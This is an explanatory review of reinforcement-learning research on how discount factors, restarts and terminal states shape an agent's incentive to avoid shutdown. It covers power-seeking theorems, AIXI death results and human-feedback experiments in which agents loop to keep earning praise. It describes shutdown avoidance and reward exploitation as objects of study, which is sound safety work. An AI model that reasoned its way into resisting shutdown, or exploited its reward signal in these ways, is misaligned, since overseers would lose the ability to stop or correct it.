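An agent can learn to restart often when the penalty for restarting is small. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to run forward. In one version of the training, a fall ended the episode. In the other, it led to a restart with a penalty of 10. They then tested both kinds of policy for 10,000 steps with restarts. With the SAC learning algorithm, a humanoid trained with restarts fell and restarted about 164 times and received a reward of 8.0 per step. The humanoid trained on episodes restarted 1.4 times on average and received 6.2 per step.

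When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the SAC humanoid's restarts fell from 215 to 2, while its reward per step, excluding penalties, stayed at about 7.6. Restarts also fell for most of the other robots and algorithms.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When falling led to a restart, Hopper learned to dive forward and fall repeatedly, because diving is faster than hopping. Its reward included a bonus of 1 for every step except the one on which it fell. If no reward could follow a fall, these bonuses would add up to a strong reason to stay upright. With instant restarts, each fall lost the robot only one step's bonus, which hardly changed the average reward. Farrahi and Mahmood replaced the bonus with a penalty of 500 per fall, and the robot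 then learned to hop.

Endless restarts can also change which way of finishing is best. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) compare a robot that reaches a goal once, at the lowest total cost, with one that collects a bonus and returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. They show that the same plan is best in both cases only if the bonus lies within a certain range. Suppose the cheapest route costs 10 and takes 10 steps, a faster route costs 12 and takes 6, and idling costs 0.1 per step. If the bonus is below 9, the restarting robot minimizes its average cost per step by idling forever. Between 9 and 15, the cheapest route is best. Above 15, the faster route is best because the robot collects the bonus more often.

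### Subtracting the average during learning

The common term in the discounted value doesn't help an agent choose between ways of continuing, yet a standard algorithm has to learn it separately for every state. Small errors in estimating a value of 100 can hide a difference of 1 between two actions. Reward centring avoids this by keeping a running estimate of the average reward, R̄, and subtracting it from each reward before the value update:

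R̄ ← R̄ + β (r − R̄)

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r − R̄ + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here β sets how quickly the estimate of the average changes. A variant, value-based centring, uses the bracketed term in the second line to update R̄ as well. It gives a better estimate when the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced.

Naik and colleagues tested value-based centring with Q-learning on a queueing task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priorities. The table shows the size of the learned values late in training.

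| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centring | 4.8 | 26.6 | 267.9 | 1,434.5 |
| With centring | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

For γ up to 0.99, the uncentred values are about 2.4 to 2.7 times the effective horizon. At γ = 0.999, the same ratio would give a value of roughly 2,700, so the estimates were probably still rising when training stopped.

Centring also increased the reward the agents obtained. Q-learning without centring did worse on the queueing task when γ was close to 1, and the centred version performed at least as well as the uncentred one at every discount factor. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards substantially changed how the uncentred agent learned but had little effect on the centred one.

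Wan and colleagues tested value-based centring on 15 continuing control tasks and six Atari games. They measured how far each agent's reward per step exceeded that of a random policy. On the control tasks, centring raised this margin by an average of 51% for the algorithm DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 8.5% for PPO. On the Atari games, the gain was about 11% for DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. The SAC average comes almost entirely from one task, a simulated swimmer, where the margin rose by 2,273%. Across the other 14 tasks, the average gain for SAC was 7%.

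Long horizons can still cause difficulties even with centring. Without it, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the humanoid's margin over a random policy by between 42% and 75%, depending on the algorithm, in the version with automatic restarts after falls. Wan and colleagues found that a high γ did much less harm with centring, but performance still fell noticeably in many cases. Farrahi and Mahmood also found that a version of SAC with centring was less sensitive to γ than the usual episodic version, especially when γ was near 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) reports that value-based centring can become unstable in deep networks, depending on how the program computes the error that updates R̄.

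### Subtraction in a task that can end

Subtracting a constant k from every reward lowers the value of every endless run by k/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies does not change. A run that ends after n steps loses only k(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). In an episodic task, subtracting a positive constant therefore penalizes long runs more than short ones.

Subtracting the average reward, R̄ = 1, removes the whole advantage of staying on for the cleaning robot that earns 1 per step until a permanent shutdown. Each step of work then earns 0, as does pressing the switch, so working for ever and stopping at once are both worth 0 at every discount factor. Without centring, working for ever was worth 99 more than stopping at once at γ = 0.99. If the robot gets a one-off reward of 20 for ending, centring makes it end at every γ, whereas without centring it would continue at any γ above 0.95.

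Subtracting the average reward can also remove the incentive to finish a task. Naik and colleagues describe a robot that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so it does best by getting there quickly. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward 0, and the robot then has no reason to reach the goal. They therefore advise against applying the method directly to episodic tasks.

These effects occur because the program fixes the value of the terminal state at 0. If it instead treated "off" as an ordinary state and kept subtracting 1 on every step the cleaning robot spends there, then at γ = 0.99 "off" would be worth −100 and pressing the switch −99, which would restore the original gap of 99. Whether centring removes the preference for staying on therefore depends on whether the environment sends a "done" signal.

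When rewards are uneven, centring leaves a small preference for or against ending that depends on the state. If the three-state loop had an exit worth 0, a centred agent would give up about 1 unit of reward to avoid ending at A, and about the same to be allowed to end at B. These amounts hardly change with γ.

### Whether the discount factor belongs to the problem

*Reward Centering* treats γ as a setting of the learning algorithm, not as part of the task. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the argument for continuing tasks. To compare two policies, a designer needs a single score for each, but discounting gives a separate value for every state, and one policy may be better in some states and worse in others. A natural solution is to average the values, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. This average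 always equals the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ. In the three-state loop at γ = 0.8, for example, the mean of the three values is 5. Because 1 − γ is the same for all policies, the ranking is the same at every discount factor. In the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) concludes that γ is not part of the problem specification.

Changing γ can still change behaviour. Q-learning and similar algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which isn't the same as maximising the weighted average. Naik and colleagues show this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. With γ = 0 it takes the 1, and with γ = 0.9 it waits for the 2. They accept that for such algorithms γ "actually changes the problem being solved".

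A sufficiently high γ would avoid the conflict. Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold above which the best discounted policy also has the highest average reward. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) shows that it is hard to choose a γ above this threshold without knowing the problem. It calls any lower γ myopic, which is a broader use of the word than usual. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.01 per step, or walk without reward to a place where it would receive 1 per step. The best discounted policy is to walk only if γ is above about 0.955 when the walk takes 100 steps, or above about 0.995 when it takes 1,000.

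The main objection concerns tasks that can end. Naik and colleagues limit their argument to continuing tasks, and accept total reward per episode as the natural objective for tasks that end. An agent that can be shut down permanently may fit neither category, since it might run forever or be shut down. Ranking its policies by average reward would commit the designer to an agent that accepts any finite loss of reward to avoid shutdown, which is a substantial choice about what the agent should do.

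Dewanto and Gallagher hold that γ belongs to the problem when it describes something real, such as a constant chance that someone shuts a robot down or that its engine fails. But γ can also describe a restart. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that discounting weights each state by how often an agent would visit it if it returned to the start with probability 1 − γ at every step. For a given starting state, an agent with γ = 0.99 therefore ranks policies the same way as an average-reward agent with a 1% chance of restarting after each step. We can't tell from the discount factor alone whether the designer means a permanent ending or a restart.

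Georgiev and colleagues argue that discounting is unnecessary when a robot can end its task, because the total cost of reaching the goal is already finite. They also show that discounting can stop the robot from ever finishing. In their example, cells numbered 0 to 5 lie in a row, each step from cell x costs x + 1, and the run ends at cell 5. Reaching the goal from cell 0 costs 15 in total, while staying at cell 0 costs 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the discounted costs are 11.4 for reaching the goal and 10 for staying, so the robot stays. It heads for the goal only if γ is above about 0.916, so in this example a shorter horizon keeps the robot running.

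## What is proved about optimal agents and ending

A break-even calculation describes one agent with one reward function. Researchers have also proved theorems about which agents, across whole classes, would avoid being shut down. These theorems concern optimal policies, which achieve the highest possible value from every state. In one group of theorems, the sign of the reward determines whether an agent avoids ending, whatever the discount factor. In another, agents avoid ending because it leaves them with fewer options, but the main result about shutdown applies only to agents that maximise average reward.

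### Death as the end of all percepts

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected return. After each action, it receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, there is a 3% chance that no percept arrives and the agent, with nothing to respond to, never acts again.

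This model assigns no reward to death, but Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The value of a policy is the sum of rewards over possible futures, each weighted by its discount and probability. Adding futures in which the agent dies and then receives 0 for ever does not change the sum.

Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. After an action that leads to certain death, every percept has a probability of 0, so every term in the sum is 0 and the action is worth 0. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0. If no reward is negative, that action's value must be positive, so the agent prefers it and avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value, so the agent takes the fatal action.

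The value function in these proofs is the discounted sum of rewards divided by the total discount weight from the present step onward. With ordinary discounting, this equals the return multiplied by 1 − γ. The proofs use only the sign of the value, which dividing by a positive number doesn't change, so the horizon doesn't affect whether the agent seeks or avoids death. Even an agent with γ = 0 avoids certain death if some action gives a positive reward now, because an agent that dies loses the current step's reward too. The cleaning robot with γ = 0 was indifferent to its off switch only because it still received that step's reward when it pressed the switch.

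The value of death stays at 0 when the rewards are moved from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, so death changes from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, since an agent clever enough to be dangerous would also be able to end itself. They accept that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

The discount factor matters again when rewards have both signs. Suppose continuing gives a reward of −1 at the present step and 0.5 at every later step. Its normalised value is 0.5γ − (1 − γ), which is positive only if γ is above 2/3, so an agent with γ = 0.5 ends and one with γ = 0.9 continues. With the signs reversed, the agent with γ = 0.5 continues and the one with γ = 0.9 ends. The theorems cover only actions that are certain to cause death. When an action only risks death, the choice can depend on the horizon,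 as it did for the robot's shortcut past the staircase.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and the longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that the environment is safe. Suppose an agent starts with equal belief in a world with a 1% risk of death per step and an otherwise identical world with no risk. After surviving 100 steps it gives the risky world a probability of 27%, and after 500 steps less than 1%. This happens even if the risk is real, because only death would be evidence of it, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. An agent that considers its risk negligible would give up very little reward to remove it. Survival is evidence only about actions the agent has tried, so an agent that has never jumped off a cliff has no evidence that jumping is safe.

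### What "most reward functions" means

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. They start with an assignment of rewards to states and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states. One action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if at least as many permutations favour it as favour the other, whatever the starting assignment. A tie is therefore enough, although under extra conditions they also rule out the reverse claim.

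"Most" is therefore much weaker than "almost all", the phrase Saklakov uses to restate the result. If one of eight states has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, one in eight permutations puts the 1 in the shutdown state and makes shutdown the only optimal choice.

Turner and colleagues also depart from the usual convention for terminal states. Their shutdown state has its own reward R, which the agent keeps collecting forever, so shutdown is worth R/(1 − γ). Because reward accumulates in running states too, their only advantage is that the agent can choose the best of several futures from them.

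Their measure of power captures this advantage. To calculate a state's power, they take its optimal value, subtract the state's own reward once, average the result over reward functions, and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 at every discount factor, which is the average of one such reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

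Without the rescaling, the average difference in value between these two states is γ/(6(1 − γ)), or 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. This is the break-even amount for a steady reward of 1/6. A longer horizon increases the difference, but the running state has the higher average value at every γ above 0.

### How the results depend on the discount factor

Turner and colleagues compare the options that different states or actions leave open. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.

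| Comparison | Main condition | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Power of two states | Paths from one contain a copy of the paths from the other | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| How often each of two actions is optimal | Paths after one contain a copy of the paths after the other | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Power of two states | Long-run cycles from one contain a copy of those from the other | γ = 1 |
| Where the best policies settle | One set of long-run cycles contains a copy of a separate set | Average reward only |

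The results that hold for every γ are hard to apply because the paths must match step by step. A state that takes three steps to reach cannot replace one that takes two, since discounting weights them differently. The average-reward results require comparing only the states the agent settles into, regardless of how it gets there, so they cover many more environments.

The general result about avoiding shutdown concerns average-optimal policies. For most reward functions, such a policy doesn't settle in any one given state, provided there is another state where the agent could stay for ever. This applies as much to idling in the centre of a room as to shutdown. But a robot can leave the centre of a room after entering it, whereas it can't leave a terminal state, so it can avoid settling there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man position in which moving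 left means immediate death and the other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Average-optimal policies tend to move right rather than left, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the game's score.

The paper proves less for γ just below 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in power at γ = 1 persists at values close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding claim about optimal actions to future work. Blackwell's threshold gives a partial result. If shutdown is not average-optimal for a given permutation, it is also not optimal under discounting once γ is above the threshold for that permutation. However, the threshold may be very close to 1, and discounting can break ties in average reward.

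An action that leads to a state with greater power also isn't necessarily optimal more often. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. The more powerful state offers an extra destination, but going through it is a detour for an agent that gets more reward at one of the others.

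### Shutdown and two rooms

One small environment shows how much these details matter. From the start, the agent can shut down or enter a room on the left or right, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them, while in the left room it can stay in only one. The environment has eight states, including the start and shutdown.

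Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes this example from Turner and colleagues and concludes that shutdown is the least often optimal of the three acts at every discount factor. Counting permutations for two simple sets of rewards shows that this conclusion holds only with a small change to the rooms. The table gives the number of permutations, out of eight, in which each act is optimal for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. A tie counts for every act involved.

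| Act | One state pays 1, the rest 0 | One state pays 0, the rest 1 | One state pays 0, and the agent can stay at the entrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Go left | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Go right | 4 | 7 | 7 |

When only one state gives a reward, shutdown is clearly the least often optimal. But if every state except one gives a reward, shutdown does better than going left. An agent that goes left must pass through the entrance, so it loses a step's reward if the entrance is the state without one, while the shutdown state gives the same reward at every step from the first.

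If the agent can stay at the entrance, shutdown is optimal no more often than going left, whatever the rewards and the discount factor. Suppose some set of rewards makes shutdown better than going left. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than the entrance, because otherwise the agent could do as well by staying at the entrance. If we swap those two rewards, staying at the entrance gives what shutdown gave before, and shutdown gives less, so going left is better. Each reward function that makes shutdown better can therefore be paired with one that makes going left better. The same argument works for the room on the right.

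In the original rooms, the horizon moderately affects how often shutdown is optimal. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal in a third of cases as γ approaches 0, because the agent then compares only the next three states. When the agent maximizes average reward, shutdown is optimal in about 24% of cases.

### Does it follow that real agents would resist?

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* argues from these theorems that, because most goals conflict with human goals, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Thorstad disputes this inference.

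One objection is that the theorems concern shutdown, while people fear that AI systems will take control from humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They define power as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent that wants to save the whales could seek it too.

Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents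 want, and shutdown being a single state shows little about how they would treat it.

Thorstad also argues that we can't infer from permutations how an agent is likely to behave. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most permutations of that person's values favour a crime, and adding more possible crimes raises the proportion, but neither fact makes a crime more likely. The likelihood depends on how the person came to have those values. Similarly, an agent that prefers shutdown to harming people may have learned this preference reliably rather than by luck.

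The best reply is Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which answers an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes rather than discounted rewards. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing. It can also do other things, so survival gives it at least as many options. If its goals are random, it is more likely to choose survival than destruction, and it may give something up or take some risk to survive. This argument doesn't depend on how many states a designer uses to represent "off".

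Tarsney accepts that it has limits, because many choices open some options and close others, and then the better choice depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule one out, leaving the other two equally likely, or give one a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one does best to rule that one out, which raises its chance of success from 4/5 to 1. An agent that wants only one outcome does best to favour it, which gives a 3/5 chance of success instead of 1/2. The two-room example follows the same pattern, since shutdown does well when almost every state gives reward and badly when only one does.

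Tarsney argues that instrumental reasoning of this kind is most predictive for agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, which almost any goal would make attractive. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems are close to random. The reply therefore supports the claim that survival is useful for most goals, but it doesn't refute Thorstad's point about learned values.

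### From optimal policies to trained agents

Both groups of theorems describe agents that already have an optimal policy, and neither covers how an agent learns one. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. In their example, an agent can go left to reach either of two final states, or right to reach any of three, but two of the three each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it has more power on the left.

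*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results from optimal policies to any decision procedure that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings, such as its reward function. The theorem still only counts the settings that lead to each outcome, and doesn't establish which settings training would produce.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap. They assume that the agent learns a reward function in training, and that all reward functions for which its training behaviour is optimal are equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue, and from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Its training does not constrain the rewards it assigns to the new states, so all permutations of those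 rewards are equally likely.

In this model no reward is negative and the shutdown state gives its reward only once, so the reward accumulated in running states matters again. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a goal that favours continuing, provided the discounted number of visits to that state is more than 1. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside.

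The number n depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the agent could stay forever in any of four states, which take 1, 2, 10 and 100 steps to reach. The discounted number of visits to a state d steps away is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 for the nearest state at any γ above 0, for the state 2 steps away when γ is above 0.5, for the state 10 steps away when γ is above about 0.82, and for the state 100 steps away when γ is above about 0.97.

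| γ | States that qualify | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4/5 |

Shortening the horizon lowers the guaranteed share, but this is only a minimum, so the true share at γ = 0.4 could be much higher than a half. At γ = 0 no state qualifies, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad calls this implausible for current systems, which learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption, and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, among those they would like to see relaxed or tested.

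The theorem also requires that shutdown be new to the agent. If training includes many shutdown requests and rewards the agent for complying, its behaviour in training constrains how it values shutdown, and the permutation argument no longer applies to those cases.

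## Experiments that vary the discount factor

Theorems about optimal agents do not show how changing only the discount factor affects a learning agent's behavior, but an experimenter can test this by training the same agent at several discount factors and counting how often it reaches a terminal state. Knox and Stone did so with agents that learn from human trainers. Their results are more than ten years old and come from very small tasks, but they directly measure whether a longer horizon keeps an agent from ending its run. The trainer wants the agent to reach a goal, which ends the episode, so an agent that keeps running has failed.

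### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

In these experiments, a person watches the agent move and presses one key to reward it (+1) and another to punish it (−1). Faster pressing gives a stronger signal. A program called TAMER learns to predict how much reward this person would give for each action in each state. A second program uses those predictions as its reward function and picks the actions with the highest return at a given γ. At γ = 0, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

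People tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone looked at 46 trainers from earlier studies. Of these, 27 had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught one to drive a simulated car. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and one gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave mostly praise. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* also reports a positive bias among untrained people who taught a simulated robot.

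This habit can create what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a series of actions that brings the agent back to where it began and earns more reward than punishment. A trainer might praise a robot for each step towards a door and punish it only mildly for walking back. If the loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), or 50 at γ = 0.99. Reaching the goal ends the episode and all later reward. For an agent standing next to the goal, the last step would have to earn more than 50 to be worth more than the loop, so the trainer would have to press the reward key about fifty times for that step. The threshold falls to 5 at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough.

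*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar trap in which the goal is shutdown itself. If people want an agent to shut down, the agent may come to treat the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves. It then has a reason to stay on and keep collecting that reward. The argument is theoretical, and the positive-circuit experiments come closest to testing it.

### Fixed reward models in mountain car

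In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car must drive back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone used recordings of 19 people training agents on this task to build a fixed reward model for each person. They then trained new agents on each model at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. Each agent had 4,000 episodes to learn. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top, so the worst possible performance was 400 steps in every episode.

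Over the last 500 episodes, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. As γ rose, performance fell but the agents collected more reward per episode, and with every model the agent collected more at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents with long horizons had therefore learned to earn more reward by not finishing. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each drove around roughly the same circuit until time ran out. At γ = 1, the agents often did well early in training and got worse as they learned more.

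The reward models were fixed, so the trainers could not have caused these differences by changing their feedback. But the trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, and had probably adapted to learners that respond only to immediate reward. Someone teaching a far-sighted agent might notice the loops and punish them.

### Live trainers in a grid world

To allow for this, Knox and Stone ran a second experiment with live trainers. A simulated robot had to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps, and each step lasted 0.8 seconds. The planning program had the map and updated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so the robot acted almost optimally for its current reward model. A failure to reach the water was therefore unlikely to come from poor planning.

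Knox and Stone recruited people online and randomly assigned each to a robot with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They told the participants to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

Success fell as γ rose. Judging by the group sizes and significance tests, the robot reached the water all five times for ten of ten trainers at γ = 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The difference from γ = 0 was significant at 0.9 (p = 0.0325) and at 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at 0.7 (p = 0.4444). Even a short horizon can cause the problem. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is only ten steps, about half the length of the shortest route, yet half the robots failed to reach the water all five times.

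The groups were small, and the analysis covers 42 of the 50 people recruited. Knox and Stone's earlier report of the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, attributes the exclusions to typing mistakes, errors in the logs and three people who gave too little feedback. Six of the eight exclusions were in the groups with γ at 0.99 or 1, so the results for those groups are the least certain.

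The trainers adapted to their robots. At γ = 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of praise to punishment. When γ was high, heavy praise increased the value of staying in the maze.

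Even so, Knox and Stone found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 final reward models (83.3%), though an overview earlier in their paper gives 86.6%. Half of the trainers who had punished more than they praised had also created one. A robot with such a reward model would loop forever if it maximised return at γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the robot still goes to the water unless looping is worth more, so a positive circuit doesn't always prevent success.

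### Returning the agent to the start

Another possible explanation for the grid-world result is that the robot stayed in a loop because of the praise it got there, regardless of whether reaching the water ended the episode. Knox and Stone tested this by repeating the experiment as a continuing task instead of an episodic one. When the robot reached the water, it now moved to the start of the maze, and the planning program counted the rewards it would earn from there.

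The change greatly reduces the reward needed for the last step because, as with the cleaning robot that could restart, ending one run allows another to begin. Suppose again that the robot earns 0.5 per step in a loop at γ = 0.99, and that it would earn at the same rate after returning to the start. Staying in the loop is worth 50. Reaching the water is worth the reward for that step plus 49.5 (0.99 × 50). That reward now has to be more than 0.5, instead of more than 50.

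With 107 trainers, Knox and Stone found no significant differences in success between discount factors below 1. The robot reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99, the highest rate of any group, and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The difference between 0.99 and 1 was just short of significance (p = 0.0574). Knox and Stone had expected γ = 1 to do badly in a task without an end. Giving mostly positive feedback was no longer associated with failure.

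A long horizon stopped being a disadvantage when reaching the water no longer cut off future reward. The two versions of the experiment used different people at different times, which could also have affected the results. However, robots with γ = 0 ignore everything after the current step, so the change in future reward cannot affect them, and their success rates did not differ significantly between the versions. The comparison therefore supports the explanation that far-sighted robots avoided the water because reaching it cut off future reward.

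This solution depends on what the agent expects to happen next. Knox and Stone describe the continuing version as a way of "tricking the agent", since the task can still be episodic. This version has the same effect as giving the terminal state the value of a fresh start. An agent that knew it was being shut down permanently would have no fresh start to count. The next section covers this and other changes to endings.

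### What agents with short horizons failed to learn

Shortening the horizon also had a drawback. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned to reach the water in the continuing version and tested them in situations outside their training.

In one test, each robot started in turn from ten different cells off the best route and had 100 steps to find the water. Robots trained with higher discount factors succeeded more often. Of the 19 successful robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten cells.

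In the other test, Knox and Stone blocked the best route two cells before the water, so the robot had to find a way round.

| γ in training | Robots that found a way round |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

A robot with γ = 0 learns only which action its trainer approves of in each cell. If a wall blocks that action, or the robot starts in a cell where it never received feedback, it has little basis for choosing what to do. A far-sighted robot can also learn that the area around the water is valuable, and use the map to get there by another route. It can learn this only if the trainer's feedback contains some information about the goal, which may be why more than half of the robots trained at γ = 0.99 still failed the blocked-route test.

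The comparison is weakened because robots with different discount factors may have visited different cells during training, and some of the advantage could come from that experience. Still, the results illustrate the trade-off between shutdownability and usefulness that Thornley describes. In the episodic version, a designer could get a robot to end its run by setting γ to 0, but the robot would then depend on step-by-step instruction.

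### Less exact planning

A planner can update every state repeatedly in a maze of 30 cells, but not in most realistic tasks, so practical algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this restriction by giving some robots a planner that searched possible routes of up to 40 steps from the current cell. All robots in this experiment had γ = 0.99.

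In the continuing version, robots with the local planner first reached the water after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 for robots with the full planner. Knox and Stone suggest that praise again caused the difference. All values started at 0, so cells where the robot had received praise looked better than cells it had never tried. The robot kept returning to familiar cells and did not discover the reward near the water.

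With the local planner, success was about the same whether reaching the water ended the episode or returned the robot to the start. However, ending the episode may have made robots more likely to abandon the best route after finding it. Seven of nine went back to slower routes in the episodic version, compared with four of eleven in the continuing version. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.0923).

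Knox and Stone found a similar result in mountain car when they made the task continuing and again used an algorithm that favours nearby states. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the top 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. But its performance still declined as γ rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. An agent can therefore run for too long because it overvalues what it already knows, even if it isn't avoiding the ending itself. An experimenter who only counts finished episodes cannot tell which of these is the cause.

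Another experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. Falling in also ended the episode, or returned the robot to the start in the continuing version. The pit stops trainers from using constant punishment as an easy way to teach a far-sighted robot to reach the water. In the original maze, a robot punished for everything it does hurries to the water because that is the only way to end the episode. With the pit nearby, it can end the episode sooner by falling in.

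The experiment had 59 trainers and again used γ = 0.99. Robots with the full planner were much more likely to reach the water ten times in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001). In the episodic version, robots with the local planner succeeded more often than those with the full planner (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suspect that the local planner was less able to find the positive circuits. If so, a flaw in the reward function can do more damage as the agent gets better at planning, and success with a weak agent is only limited evidence that a stronger one will succeed.

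Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical applications, where local planning is hard to avoid. They suggest that researchers pursue longer horizons in continuing tasks because of what agents with longer horizons can learn about the goal.

### Later studies of positive circuits

Other researchers have since found positive circuits in a similar task. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. After each move, the trainer chose a response on a scale from −1, a mild shock, to +1, a few treats. For 36 of the 39 trainers, the responses added up to a net reward for walking along the path and then back through the garden to the start.

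The average reward for this six-step loop was 1.20, or 0.2 per step. At γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 20, while walking directly to the house takes four steps and can earn at most 4. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. Of these trainers, 24 still gave the loop a net positive reward, although its average reward fell to 0.67. Some trainers had begun to give less praise as the dog improved.

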